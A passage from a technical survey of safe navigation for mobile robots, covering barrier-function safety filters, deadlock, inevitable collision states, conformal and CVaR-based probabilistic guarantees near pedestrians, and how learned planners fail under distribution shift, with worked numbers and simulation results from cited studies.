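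Proofs in continuous time also assume that the filter updates continuously. Gaps between updates matter little for a robot that can change velocity instantly. With α = 0.75 and ten updates a second, it can use up at most 7.5% of its remaining clearance between updates, so it still never reaches a static obstacle. A robot with momentum has to add to its stopping distance the distance it covers between updates, which is 20 centimetres at 2 metres per second. Faster calculation doesn't necessarily make updates more frequent. Bahati and colleagues solved Poisson's equation in under a third of a millisecond, but the whole process from camera image to new h ran at only about 10 hertz.

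Finally, the filter needs at least one permitted command to choose from. Near static obstacles, a robot that can stop instantly always has one, because h doesn't change at zero speed. A robot with limited braking may have none. If it turns a corner too fast and finds a box within its stopping distance, it is in an unrecoverable state before the filter makes its first correction. The design therefore has to include the speed limit for the visible distance, which prevents this. Near people, the filter also needs a prediction of where they will go.

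Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, note that treating each of several obstacles as a hard limit can often leave the solver without a solution. The designer then has to specify a fallback, most obviously hard braking. The proof does not cover this braking, and a certified emergency stop has to meet separate requirements.

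### Robots that are safe but stuck

A filter can also satisfy every assumption and still leave the robot stuck short of its goal. Suppose the goal lies directly behind a round pillar and the policy drives straight towards the goal. The filter removes the movement towards the pillar, and the policy's command has no sideways movement, so the robot slows to a stop at the edge of the safety margin. Control engineers call this an *undesired equilibrium*.

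*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) simulates this case. With the initial controller, the robot ended up at the stuck point from a region of starting positions. No choice of settings for a simple linear controller can remove such points entirely. At best, a single unstable one remains, which the robot leaves after a small disturbance. Training the controller together with the filter appears to have achieved this, and all the simulated paths then reached the goal.

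Obstacles with hollows, such as the inside of an L-shaped wall, are harder. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) points out that a robot can circle endlessly near them even if there is no point where it would stop. Bahati and colleagues consider deadlock a fundamental limitation of all filters that don't look ahead, and say the usual remedy is a navigation layer that steers the robot away from places where it would get stuck. *Layered Safety* instead puts a predictive filter in front of the real-time one to plan a short path that satisfies the barrier condition at every step. This can take a robot around a pillar, but the robot would still get trapped in a dead end longer than the planned path.

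A filter may also block a passable route. Compton and colleagues warn that their flat map could cause this, although it didn't in their experiments. Certifying more of the truly recoverable states reduces this overcaution. But according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, how often a filter intervenes also depends on its design and the choice of barrier.

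Dawood and colleagues measured how overcaution affected a simulated wheeled robot during training among pillars and L-shaped walls. A fixed filter with hard limits prevented every collision, but in the two harder environments the robot reached fewer goals than with any other method. They replaced the hard limits with adjustable weights on the distances to obstacles, and trained a second policy to raise or lower these weights as the robot moved. The robot then reached more goals, with close to zero collisions. But the weights only penalize approaching an obstacle, so this filter no longer rules out a collision even if its model and sensor data are perfect.

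## Moving obstacles: prediction errors and probabilistic guarantees

No safety filter can rule out every collision with a moving obstacle. If a forklift reverses towards a robot that has a wall behind it and people on both sides, only the driver can prevent a collision. Guarantees for moving obstacles therefore cover something weaker than "no collisions", hold only with a stated probability, or both.

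### Collisions that no command can prevent

An *inevitable collision state* is one from which the robot will eventually collide with something, whatever path it follows. It is the opposite of a recoverable state. The paper that introduced the idea, *Inevitable collision states*, defines it for both fixed and moving obstacles. A textbook section, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle driving at 100 kilometres per hour towards a large wall 2 metres away. It will hit the wall in 0.07 seconds, and neither braking nor steering can prevent the collision. At low speeds, the region of these states is hardly larger than the obstacle itself, but it grows greatly as speed increases.

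An engineer can work out the region of inevitable collision states around a wall from the robot's speed, brakes and steering, but for a person the engineer would also need to know where the person will walk. Assuming the person will move in the worst possible way doesn't help much, because anyone who wants to bump into a slow robot can do so, and almost every state near people then counts as an inevitable collision state.

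Many designers settle for *passive motion safety*, which means that the robot is at rest if a collision happens. The robot must then be able to stop before anyone could reach it. The earlier robot has a delay of 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. From 1 metre per second, it needs 0.7 metres and 1.2 seconds to stop. If people approach at up to 1.5 metres per second, a person could cover 1.8 metres in that time, so the robot needs 2.5 metres of free space. From 2 metres per second, it needs 5.7 metres. With someone 1 metre away, it can travel at no more than 0.37 metres per second.

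This guarantee requires only an upper limit on how fast people move, and no prediction of where they will go. But it doesn't rule out injuries to people who run into the stationary robot.

Unavoidable collisions also distort training. Hart and Okhrin (2022), in *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance*, generated 64,000 scenarios by placing the robot and the obstacles at random, as is common in training. In each scenario they tried 121 combinations of forward force and turning torque, holding each constant while the obstacles moved in straight lines, and counted how many led to a collision. No combination led to a collision in about 36% of scenarios, and every combination did in about 24%. A robot trained this way could therefore learn little about which command to prefer in roughly 60% of its scenarios.

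The 24% is probably too high because it assumes constant commands, whereas a real robot can brake first and turn later. Hart and Okhrin themselves criticise this assumption. Still, their robot trained on random scenarios passed only 70% to 75% of a separate set of tests, and robots trained on a larger share of risky scenarios did much better. Training on only the riskiest scenarios worked less well than training on a mixture weighted towards them.

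The same problem affects collision rates in tests. If a collision really was unavoidable in 24% of test scenarios, a planner with a 24% collision rate might have made no mistakes.

### Straight-line prediction and reciprocal avoidance

The simplest prediction is that everyone will keep their present speed and direction. If p is the obstacle's position relative to the robot and v is its relative velocity, the two come closest at time

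t\* = −(p · v) / ‖v‖²

and their distance is then ‖p + t\*v‖. Hart and Okhrin gave their policy both numbers for every obstacle.

Suppose a robot drives forwards at 1 metre per second. A pedestrian, 4 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right, walks left across its path at the same speed. They come closest after 3.5 seconds, when their centres are 71 centimetres apart. If the robot has a radius of 35 centimetres and the pedestrian one of 25, they miss each other by 11 centimetres. If the pedestrian walks at 0.8 metres per second instead, their centres would come within 16 centimetres of each other, so they would collide. Straight-line prediction is often accurate enough for the next half second, but small changes of pace make it unreliable over three or four seconds.

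A *velocity obstacle* is the set of robot velocities that would lead to a collision if the moving obstacle kept its current velocity. The robot picks a velocity outside this set. When two robots both do this, they may both swerve, find the way clear, and swerve back. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) prevents this by making each robot responsible for half of the velocity change needed to avoid a collision.

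ORCA relies on the other agent to do half of the avoiding. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, ran it among four simulated agents trained to avoid collisions, and it collided 3 times in 1,000 runs. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, ran it among five simulated obstacles that did not avoid the robot, and it collided in 58% of runs. The simulators also differ in other ways, but the lack of cooperation is the most likely reason for such a large gap.

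### Why a cautious robot freezes

Predictions get less accurate further into the future, so a careful planner draws a region around each predicted position and makes it larger for later times. In a crowd, these regions soon overlap and leave no safe path, which causes the freezing robot problem.

Even one person can leave the planner without a path. In a corridor 3 metres wide, the centre of a robot with a radius of 35 centimetres can use the middle 2.3 metres. A person standing in the middle blocks 60 centimetres on either side of their own centre, plus the radius of the prediction region. Once that radius reaches 55 centimetres, the planner finds no way past, although there is 1.25 metres of free floor on each side of the person and the robot is only 70 centimetres wide.

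People in a corridor usually make room for each other. A planner that treats their future paths as fixed does not account for this, so it may wait for a gap that would have opened if the robot had edged forwards. It may also wait unnecessarily because the regions it avoids are larger than the prediction errors justify. An engineer can correct their size by measuring the errors.

### Conformal prediction

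*Conformal prediction* turns a record of past errors into a region with a known chance of containing the truth. It works with any predictor, good or bad, and doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. For a forecast of where a pedestrian will be in one second, it goes like this:

1. Collect n *calibration runs*, recordings that played no part in training the predictor.
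2. In each run, measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a miss rate δ and take the error at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the radius of the region.

With 99 runs and δ = 0.1, the radius is the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. If that error is 40 centimetres, the planner draws a circle with a 40-centimetre radius around each new prediction.

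The 90% guarantee follows from ranking the next run's error together with the 99 calibration errors. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. The guarantee also holds for a poor predictor, but the circles are larger.

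A planner can use the region directly by keeping the robot at least 40 centimetres plus a safety distance from the person's predicted position. If the person is within 40 centimetres of that position, the robot is at least the safety distance from the person.

The robot needs the whole path to be safe, though, and a region that holds 90% of the time at each of 20 future steps may fail at one or more of them far more than 10% of the time. The usual remedy is to divide δ by the number of steps. With δ = 0.1 and 20 steps, each step gets 0.005, so the chance of a miss at any of the steps is at most 0.1 in total. This needs much more data, because the position in the sorted list becomes (n + 1) × 0.995, which exceeds n unless n is at least 199. With exactly 199 runs, the radius at each step is the largest error recorded there. With fewer, the formula gives an infinite radius.

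Another option is to record only the largest error over the 20 steps of each run and apply the formula to those errors. Then 99 runs are enough again, but unless the engineer first rescales the errors, the radius is the same at every step and therefore too large for the early ones.

The 90% is also an average over all situations. It may consist of 98% in empty corridors and 60% at a busy doorway.

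### When people react to the robot

The proof assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of seeing their errors would be the same in any order. Independent recordings made under the same conditions satisfy this assumption, but two hundred forecasts from a single three-minute recording don't, because their errors are related.

People who react to the robot violate the assumption, and more data cannot fix this. Suppose an engineer records pedestrians around a cautious robot, computes the radius and installs a planner that drives more assertively. The pedestrians now sidestep more, so their movements no longer match the recordings. The engineer can record them again and compute a new radius, but the new radius changes how the robot drives, which again changes how the pedestrians move.

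Strawn and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot does not affect how the other agents move. Yet the other agents in their simulator run a collision-avoidance policy and can sense those around them, so they presumably do react to it. As a check, the researchers compared prediction errors at different distances between agents and found no significant shift. This is reassuring for the simulator, but it is little evidence that the assumption would hold in a real setting such as a hospital corridor.

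### From one forecast to a whole run

A robot makes a new forecast at every control cycle, and any of them can be wrong, so limiting the risk of each plan doesn't limit the risk of the whole journey. Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, show this with a robot that must pass three obstacles whose exact positions are uncertain. Its first plan carries risks of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to the permitted 0.3. After passing the first obstacle safely, the robot drops that risk from its total and switches to a shorter path with risks of 0.2 and 0.1. The new plan also stays within 0.3, but the chance of a crash over the whole journey is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. (The paper gives 0.51, which doesn't match its own figures.) Axelrod and colleagues fix this by having the robot keep track of the risk it has already taken, which would leave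 it a limit of 0.1 after the first obstacle.

The conformal safety filter of Strawn and colleagues has a similar difficulty. One network predicts where the other agents will be over the next seven steps (0.7 seconds), and conformal prediction puts uncertainty regions around those predictions. A second network takes the predictions, the regions and the original policy's path, and outputs commands that keep the robot close to that path but outside the regions.

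Strawn and colleagues chose δ = 0.01. Their runs last about 80 steps, so dividing δ over a run leaves 0.000125 per step and requires at least 7,999 calibration runs. With the 1,000 they had, their formula would give infinite radii, so the finite regions in the experiments cannot support a 99% guarantee for a whole run. For the seven steps of a single forecast, 699 runs are enough, but the guarantee still depends on the second network keeping the robot out of the regions, and they acknowledge that imperfect learning may violate it.

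The filter worked well in simulation. In 1,000 runs with four other agents, it reduced the learned policy's collisions from 49 to 10 and its time-outs from 14 to 8, while the average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. When the regions were based on an assumed bell curve instead of conformal prediction, they contained the agents every time, but the robot took an average of 10.1 seconds to reach the goal. Plain ORCA collided only 3 times but timed out 27 times.

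### Adaptive conformal inference

If the errors change over time, the robot can adjust its regions as it drives. The original method of *adaptive conformal inference* adjusts the δ that goes into the ranking formula. A close relative, which is easier to follow, adjusts the radius q itself:

q ← q + η × (miss − δ)

Here "miss" is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With δ = 0.1 and η = 10 centimetres, every miss adds 9 centimetres to the radius and every hit removes 1 centimetre. The radius holds steady when there is one miss for every nine hits, which is the 10% miss rate the designer asked for.

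Adding up the adjustments over T steps gives

share of misses = δ + (final radius − first radius) / (η × T)

If the errors are bounded, so is the radius, and the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The argument doesn't need exchangeability, so it holds however people react to the robot. If errors never exceed 2 metres and the radius starts at 20 centimetres, the share of misses is at most 29% over 100 steps, 12% over 1,000 and 10.2% over 10,000.

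This result is impressive for such a simple method, but it limits only the long-run average miss rate. A rule that used an infinite radius nine times out of ten and a radius of zero the tenth time would also miss at most 10% of the time.

A more realistic problem is that misses come in clusters. Suppose the radius has settled at 20 centimetres in a quiet corridor when a group of children runs out of a classroom, and the predictions are now wrong by a metre. It takes nine misses in a row for the radius to catch up. At ten steps a second that is 0.9 seconds, in which a robot moving at 2 metres per second and a child running towards it at 3 metres per second close a gap of 4.5 metres. Another 81 steps without a miss then bring the average miss rate back to 10%, so the guarantee holds even though it gave no protection when the robot met the children.

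### CoCoNav: plan first, then check

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines adaptive regions with a classical planner. Only the predictor is learned. It uses each pedestrian's last eight positions, which the robot gets from a camera and a LiDAR, to predict the next twelve.

The system keeps a separate radius for each of the twelve steps and updates it with the rule above plus a second term that depends on the accumulated excess of misses. This term rises more and more steeply as the excess grows, until the radius becomes infinite and the next miss is impossible. The system combines the errors of all pedestrians into one by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This keeps the proof simple but makes the robot more cautious around more pedestrians. With nine pedestrians and an error of 20 centimetres for each, the combined error is 60 centimetres, and the robot has to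 allow 60 centimetres for every one of them.

CoCoNav separates planning from checking to address freezing. The planner penalises paths that enter the regions but does not forbid them, so it always produces a path. A second module then checks the whole path against the regions. If the path fails, the module checks a list of alternative manoeuvres, such as holding, slowing down, and braking straight or in a turn. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and the software records that the step had no certified action.

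The theorem limits how often the robot comes closer to someone than the required clearance:

share of steps too close ≤ δ + slack + share of steps with an untracked person or no certified action

The slack shrinks in proportion to 1/log T, so halving it means roughly squaring the number of steps. If the constant that sets its size is 1, the slack is 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and still 11 after a million, which is about 28 hours at ten steps a second. A smaller constant tightens the bound but makes infinite radii more frequent. The final term also matters, because a robot that could never certify anything would satisfy the theorem trivially. A safety case would therefore need to state how often the robot failed to certify, which the paper's performance measures don't include.

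Guo and colleagues tested the system in a simulated area of 10 by 10 metres with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, who walked towards the robot, across its path or in all directions. They ran ten trials for each combination of pedestrian number and walking pattern. The robot reached its goal in time in 83 of the 90 trials and collided in 2. A trial can count as both, because their success rate includes trials with a collision. The true collision rate could be as high as 8%.

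A planner that used the original adaptive method with hard limits rarely collided but often froze. With eight pedestrians walking towards it, it took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never arrived within the time limit. In a separate test where the prediction errors shifted, its prediction regions repeatedly became infinite.

Ten trials per setting is very few. For eight pedestrians moving in all directions, the collision rate was 10% in the main results and 20% in a second experiment, a difference of one run. In that second experiment, checking the path after planning increased the average minimum distance from 52 to 56 centimetres and added two seconds to the journey. Guo and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a four-legged robot. They note that the calibration does not account for errors in perception or in the robot's estimate of its own position.

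### Barrier functions with adjustable risk

A control barrier function limits how fast h, the measure of free space, may fall. With a moving obstacle, the next value of h is uncertain, so the filter can't simply check it. A *CVaR barrier function* applies the condition to the average of the worst fraction β of possible next values:

CVaR of next h ≥ (1 − γ) × current h

where γ, between 0 and 1, plays the part of the gain. If the condition holds, the chance of a collision at the next step is at most β.

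β is difficult to choose because a small value often leaves no permitted command in a crowd, while a large one permits too much. Wang and colleagues therefore start the filter with a cautious β at each step and raise it until some command is permitted. They also enlarge the safety zone around an approaching obstacle, by up to 41% of its radius for a head-on approach, so that the robot turns earlier. The filter takes as input the obstacles' exact current positions and velocities and a distribution of their next positions.

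The theoretical guarantee is weak. It holds only at the highest β the filter may use, which is 0.5, and only if a permitted command exists at that level. In effect, it limits the chance of violating the condition to 50% at each step.

They simulated five uncooperative obstacles in a 12-by-12-metre area, with 120 different arrangements:

| Planner | Reached the goal | Collided | Always had a permitted command |
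|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable β, enlarged zone | 91.7% | 5.8% | 100% |
| Fixed β = 0.01, ordinary zone | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Fixed β = 0.99, ordinary zone | 57.5% | 10.8% | 68.3% |
| Barrier for the worst-case movement | 26.7% | 0% | 26.7% |
| CrowdNav++ (learned, no filter) | 83.3% | 16.7% | not applicable |

The zeros in the collision column are misleading. If the filter found no permitted command at some step, the run counts as a failure but not as a collision, even though a real robot would still have had to do something. Nearly every run at β = 0.01 failed this way.

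A second comparison shows the effect of each idea separately. With the enlarged zone and β fixed at 0.01, the robot succeeded in 68.1% of runs and collided in 0.7%. With an adjustable β and the ordinary zone, it succeeded in 85.9% and collided in 13.3%. Adjusting β keeps the robot moving, and the enlarged zone gives it time to react.

In 2026 the same researchers replaced the hand-written rule with a learned one. The policy in *DiffCVaR* outputs a driving command, a risk level for each obstacle and an extra safety margin. A filter then changes the command as little as possible to satisfy the CVaR condition for the three closest obstacles. As in SAFTER, training accounts for how the filter changes the commands. Each simulated obstacle usually goes straight but sometimes swerves left or right. The simulator gives the filter the true probabilities of these movements, which a real robot would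 have to estimate.

The test was much harder, with 20 obstacles moving at up to 1.5 metres per second. Over 500 runs, the robot reached its goal in 97.0% and collided in 2.6%. The 2025 method collided in 48.0% of runs in this test, and an ordinary learned policy with a filter added only after training collided in 35.0%. With 30 obstacles, DiffCVaR's collision rate rose to 7.8%. The researchers also switched off parts of the system:

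| Version | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Learned risk level and margin | 97.0% | 2.6% |
| Fixed risk level, learned margin | 92.0% | 7.6% |
| Learned risk level, fixed margin | 85.4% | 14.0% |
| Both fixed | 84.8% | 14.4% |
| No filter | 80.4% | 19.6% |

A learned risk level made almost no difference on its own. Most of the improvement came from the learned margin, and the learned risk level helped once the robot had that margin.

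The proof for DiffCVaR covers a whole run. If the total risk over all obstacles is at most β at every step, a run of K steps has a probability of at least (1 − β)ᴷ of avoiding collisions. In the experiments β was 0.5. A seven-second run has 70 steps, and even the paper's tighter version of the bound then guarantees a safe run with a probability of less than one in a million. A 99% guarantee would require the chance of a violation at each step to be below about 0.015%. The filter may also relax its condition when no command satisfies it, and the proof then doesn't apply. The 2.6% observed in the simulator is a good rate, but the theorem provides practically no additional assurance.

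### Passages that are about to close

A filter that looks only one step ahead can let a robot drive into a doorway that a trolley is about to block, even though every command on the way in was safe when the robot carried it out. *RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) presents a planner for this situation. The planner, which doesn't learn a driving policy, uses range readings and the tracks of nearby moving obstacles. It keeps a short list of ways those obstacles might behave, such as standing still, continuing at a steady speed, giving way or driving aggressively, and gives more weight to the behaviours that best explain what it has just observed.

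At each step, the planner samples possible futures from this list and simulates every candidate command in each one. A command's score is its average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of its risk, which here is its average risk over the most dangerous futures. A local safety filter then checks the highest-scoring command.

Han and Zhu prove that enough samples give a good estimate of the tail risk under the planner's own list of behaviours. They say explicitly that this is not a guarantee about the real world. If the list doesn't include a person turning round suddenly, none of the sampled futures will include it either.

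They ran 30 trials in each of two simulated bottlenecks:

| Version | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Full RCSP | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed weights on the behaviours | 100% | 0% |
| Average risk instead of CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| CVaR without the safety filter | 18.3% | 46.7% |

Using tail risk instead of average risk resulted in one fewer collision in 60 runs, which could be luck. The safety filter made a much larger difference. In another simulator, Han and Zhu applied only this filter to the output of a standard navigation controller, and collisions fell from 14 to 1 in 30 runs, although trips took 32 seconds instead of 18.

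RCSP did better in the bottleneck test than simple versions of classical planners built for that test, which collided in almost every run. But on DynaBARN, a public benchmark with moving obstacles designed by other researchers, the classical dynamic window approach succeeded in 96.7% of runs and RCSP in 80.0%. RCSP is also hard to use on hardware because it takes about 0.54 seconds to choose a command. In that time, a robot moving at 1 metre per second and a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second come about 1.3 metres closer together.

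## Why learned planners hit obstacles when conditions change

A policy that avoids a hazard throughout training can run into it as soon as the hazard moves. In the best-known demonstration, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two standard algorithms for a million steps on a single small grid, where the agent had to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. The agent lost 1 point per step and earned 50 for reaching the goal. They then tested the algorithms on maps where the bridge was one cell higher or lower. According to DeepMind (2017), the company behind the work, the agent learned to avoid the lava in training but ran straight into it after the change.

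The agent's input contained a number for every cell of the grid, so it included the lava's new position. But on a single map, one fixed sequence of moves always reaches the goal. Training therefore never rewarded the network for making its moves depend on where the lava was.

Leike and colleagues describe two ways a policy can pass the test. It can react to the lava it senses, or it can take the path that stays furthest from the lava on the training map. The wide path, like the clearance from a proximity penalty, protects only against shifts in the lava's position that are smaller than the margin.

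Leike and colleagues deliberately trained on only one map, although a real robot would probably be trained on more. After training on many variants, the test map would have been just another map of a familiar kind. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) moved closer to practice by training on a limited number of maps and counting steps into lava separately from runs that timed out. The original task is no longer hard for a suitably trained system. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models scored very badly on it without training, but their validation scores rose steadily with training. Real robots, however, face many more kinds of change than a shifted bridge.

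### Where a change can enter

"Robust to distribution shift" is too vague a claim for a safety case, because it leaves open what changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide each step of a robot's interaction with the world into five components, any of which can change:

| Component | What it determines | Example of a change |
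|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The scene at the start of a run | More obstacles, or a repainted floor |
| Observation mechanism | How the scene becomes sensor data | A tilted camera |
| Policy implementation | How the network runs on the robot's computer | Lower numerical precision |
| Transition dynamics | What happens after a command | A wet floor, or faster pedestrians |
| Reward mechanism | How outcomes score | A higher penalty for collisions |

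A repainted floor counts as a change in the initial state because the floor itself is different, while a tilted camera produces different images of the same floor. Changes in braking and pedestrian behavior both count as changes in transition dynamics, but they should be treated separately because an engineer can measure a robot's brakes before a run and can't measure what the next pedestrian will do. A new reward doesn't change how a finished policy drives, but a risk that was acceptable around boxes may be unacceptable around people.

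Moving obstacles count as a shift only if they move differently than they did in training. For example, if they moved one cell per step in training, the dynamics change when they start moving two cells or at random. Conditions can also change during a run, such as when a robot leaves over a dry floor and returns over a wet one.

Wibowo and colleagues argue that good performance under one kind of change doesn't establish robustness to another. None of the earlier studies they selected for review tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. This gap is serious for mobile robots because their cameras get dirty and engineers often compress their networks to fit a small computer.

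### Obstacle density and shape

Obstacle density can matter much more than obstacle shape. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, used language-model agents to design and run experiments on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The robot had to cross a 30-by-30-metre room with upright cylinders scattered at random. The room held about 36 cylinders in training (0.04 per square metre) and from about 9 to 144 in the tests.

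In preliminary tests, changing the obstacles' shape or size, or the size of the room, lowered the success rate by less than ten percentage points. At the highest obstacle density, the success rate fell by tens of points. The distance between the centres of a cylinder and its nearest neighbour averages 2.5 metres at the training density and 1.25 metres at the highest. Swerving around one cylinder is therefore much more likely to bring the robot close to another, which seldom happened in training.

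The Go1 policy trained on random layouts and sensed the cylinders with 64 LiDAR beams, so it had learned to react to the obstacles it sensed. The robot arm, whose collisions with pillars thicker than those in training seem to conflict with this result, had trained on a single layout. Shape can matter too, as the humanoid's collisions with hanging tubes showed. The density result is good evidence about cylinders in this simulator, but it doesn't show that engineers can ignore shape.

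Success also drops at high obstacle density both because the scenes are unfamiliar and because they are harder. Even a planner trained in them would probably fail more often. Separating the two effects would require training a second policy at the higher density and comparing it with the first. Zhang and colleagues used the same training density in every experiment, so their results can't show how much of the drop came from unfamiliarity.

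### Appearance and sensing

A planner that steers by camera can fail when only the colours of its surroundings change. *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning* (Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated wheeled robots trained to reach a goal using an ordinary colour camera. Replacing the floor and background with two uniform colours, without changing the geometry, lowered the success rates of most of the planners compared by about 35 to 55 percentage points. One that used CLIP, a large pretrained vision model, fell from 92.8% to 38.8%. Three others, which had succeeded in 85% to 91% of training runs, fell to almost zero.

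In these planners, one network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network turns those numbers into a driving command. If the numbers depend on the floor's colour, recolouring the floor gives the second network inputs that were not in its training data, even though the free space is the same.

Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues reduced this dependence by using a LiDAR during training only. They replayed the same routes through rooms with identical geometry but different appearances, and trained the image network to produce similar numbers for matching positions. They also used the LiDAR readings to identify other images with similar surroundings, so that training didn't push the numbers for those images far apart. With this network, the success rate was 83.8% in the training scene and 82.6% after the colour change.

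The method's advantage was smaller when the changes were harder. In new scenes with plain floors, the robot succeeded in 77.7% of runs, compared with 51.1% for a standard method trained on the same images. With textured floors, different lighting and reflections, it succeeded in 49.4%, compared with 45.7% for the standard method. In ten trials with a real robot, it succeeded 60% of the time indoors and 40% outdoors, and most failures were collisions with kinds of obstacles missing from training, such as a small square kerb. Ten trials are only enough to show that the method can run on a real robot.

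The simulation results are success rates, so they don't show how many of the additional failures were collisions.

A method that copes well with a change in the scene can cope badly with a change in the sensor. Wibowo and colleagues compared published results for two methods on a simulated robot hand. The methods had similar success rates in training, about 86% and 89%. After a large colour change, the first method succeeded 60% of the time and the second 32%. After a large change in the camera's view, the first succeeded 16% of the time and the second 51%. Someone who relied on the colour test alone would have picked the worse method for a camera that might be knocked out of position.

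Testing a planner only under mild changes can also be misleading. In simulated driving, one method scored 8% higher than in training when the weather and light were slightly altered, but 76% lower in the most severe weather and 96% lower on unfamiliar road layouts.

### The robot's own dynamics

A policy also learns how the robot responds to commands. For example, a robot moving at 2 metres per second may have learned in simulation to swerve when a narrow pillar is 2 metres ahead. On a dry floor, that is just soon enough to shift it the 30 centimetres it needs to clear the pillar. On a wet floor that halves its sideways acceleration, the same command shifts it only about half as far, and it hits the pillar despite having a perfect view of it.

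A single LiDAR scan contains no information about the floor's grip. A planner that also receives its recent speeds and commands could in principle infer that the floor is slippery, but only if its training included slippery floors. Even then, it could do so only after the robot had braked or turned on the slippery area.

Learned policies can lose much of their return when conditions change, though the available comparisons don't measure collisions. In results that Wibowo and colleagues collected for a simulated running robot, random noise in the commands lowered the return by 34%, while noise of the same numerical size in the sensor readings lowered it by 84%. They warn that equal numbers don't mean equally strong disturbances. For robot arms that work from camera images, seven methods lost between 75% and 84% of their return when a different model of arm replaced the one used in training.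 The new arms also looked different, so the loss can't be attributed entirely to how they moved.

### People who behave differently

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of changed pedestrian behaviour. Its simulated robot had a top speed of 1 metre per second and moved among 20 people in a 12-by-12-metre area. In training, the people avoided collisions using ORCA, the reciprocal rule described in the previous section.

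Their planner predicts each person's path and uses adaptive conformal inference to estimate how wrong each prediction may be. It runs several versions of the adaptive update with different step sizes and favours those that have recently been most accurate. The estimates have two uses. The policy receives them as extra inputs, and constrained reinforcement learning limits how far the robot intrudes into a zone around each predicted position. The zone's radius is

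robot's radius + person's radius + estimated prediction error

If a robot has a radius of 20 centimetres and a person has a radius of 40 centimetres, an estimated error of 20 centimetres gives a zone of 80 centimetres. If the person starts to run and the estimated error rises to 60 centimetres, the zone grows to 1.2 metres. The policy may never have encountered a running person, but it has learned to keep out of zones, which is probably why the method handles the change better.

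Yao and colleagues tested three changes. They let one fifth of the people move at up to 2 metres per second, replaced ORCA with the *social force model*, in which people move as if forces pushed them apart, and arranged people in tight groups. For the learned planners, the figures below are averages over three training runs, each tested in 1,250 episodes. They give the share of episodes that ended in a collision:

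| Planner | Training conditions | One fifth rushing | Social force model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with uncertainty inputs and constraint | 2.9% | 12.8% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Learned, with uncertainty inputs only | 5.9% | 23.0% | 2.6% | 16.9% |
| Learned, with neither | 7.3% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 28.9% |
| CrowdNav++ (older learned planner) | 13.8% | 26.7% | 7.5% | 18.1% |
| ORCA (rule-based) | 27.5% | 35.0% | 4.9% | 46.7% |

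When people rushed, the full method collided half as often as the version without either addition. But its collision rate was more than four times its rate in training conditions, while the simpler planner's rate rose by a factor of 3.5. An estimate of "about 3%", based on the 2.9% measured in training conditions, would have been badly wrong once people rushed, as they do in railway stations at rush hour.

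Most of the benefit came from the constraint. Adding the uncertainty inputs alone cut the collision rate among rushing people by less than three percentage points, and adding the constraint cut it by another ten. The constraint also made the robot more cautious in general, and in training conditions it took 17.5 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 12.9 for the planner with neither addition. The main comparison doesn't include a planner with the same constraint but fixed-size zones, so it can't separate the effect of adapting the zones from the effect of keeping further away from everyone.

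The social force test was easier than the training conditions. ORCA's collision rate fell from 27.5% to 4.9%, and ORCA is a rule-based planner, so training can't explain its improvement. The test shows that a shift need not be harmful, but it is weak evidence of robustness, even though Yao and colleagues take their method's near-perfect results as a sign that it adapts well.

By the same check, the rushing test was harder for all the planners. ORCA's collision rate rose by about 7 percentage points, and the simplest learned planner's rose by more than 18 points. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, because a robot can't outrun someone moving at twice its top speed.

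The group test showed large differences between training runs of the same planner. CrowdNav++'s collision rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across the three runs, almost as large as its average. Two networks with the same design and training data can therefore behave very differently when conditions change, so a robustness test of one network may not apply to a retrained version.

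Yao and colleagues also ran their planner on a real wheeled robot outdoors without retraining it, but they report no collision rate for those runs in the main paper. They acknowledge that their method reduces the performance loss but doesn't eliminate it, and that nobody can test every possible shift.

### When the predictions get worse

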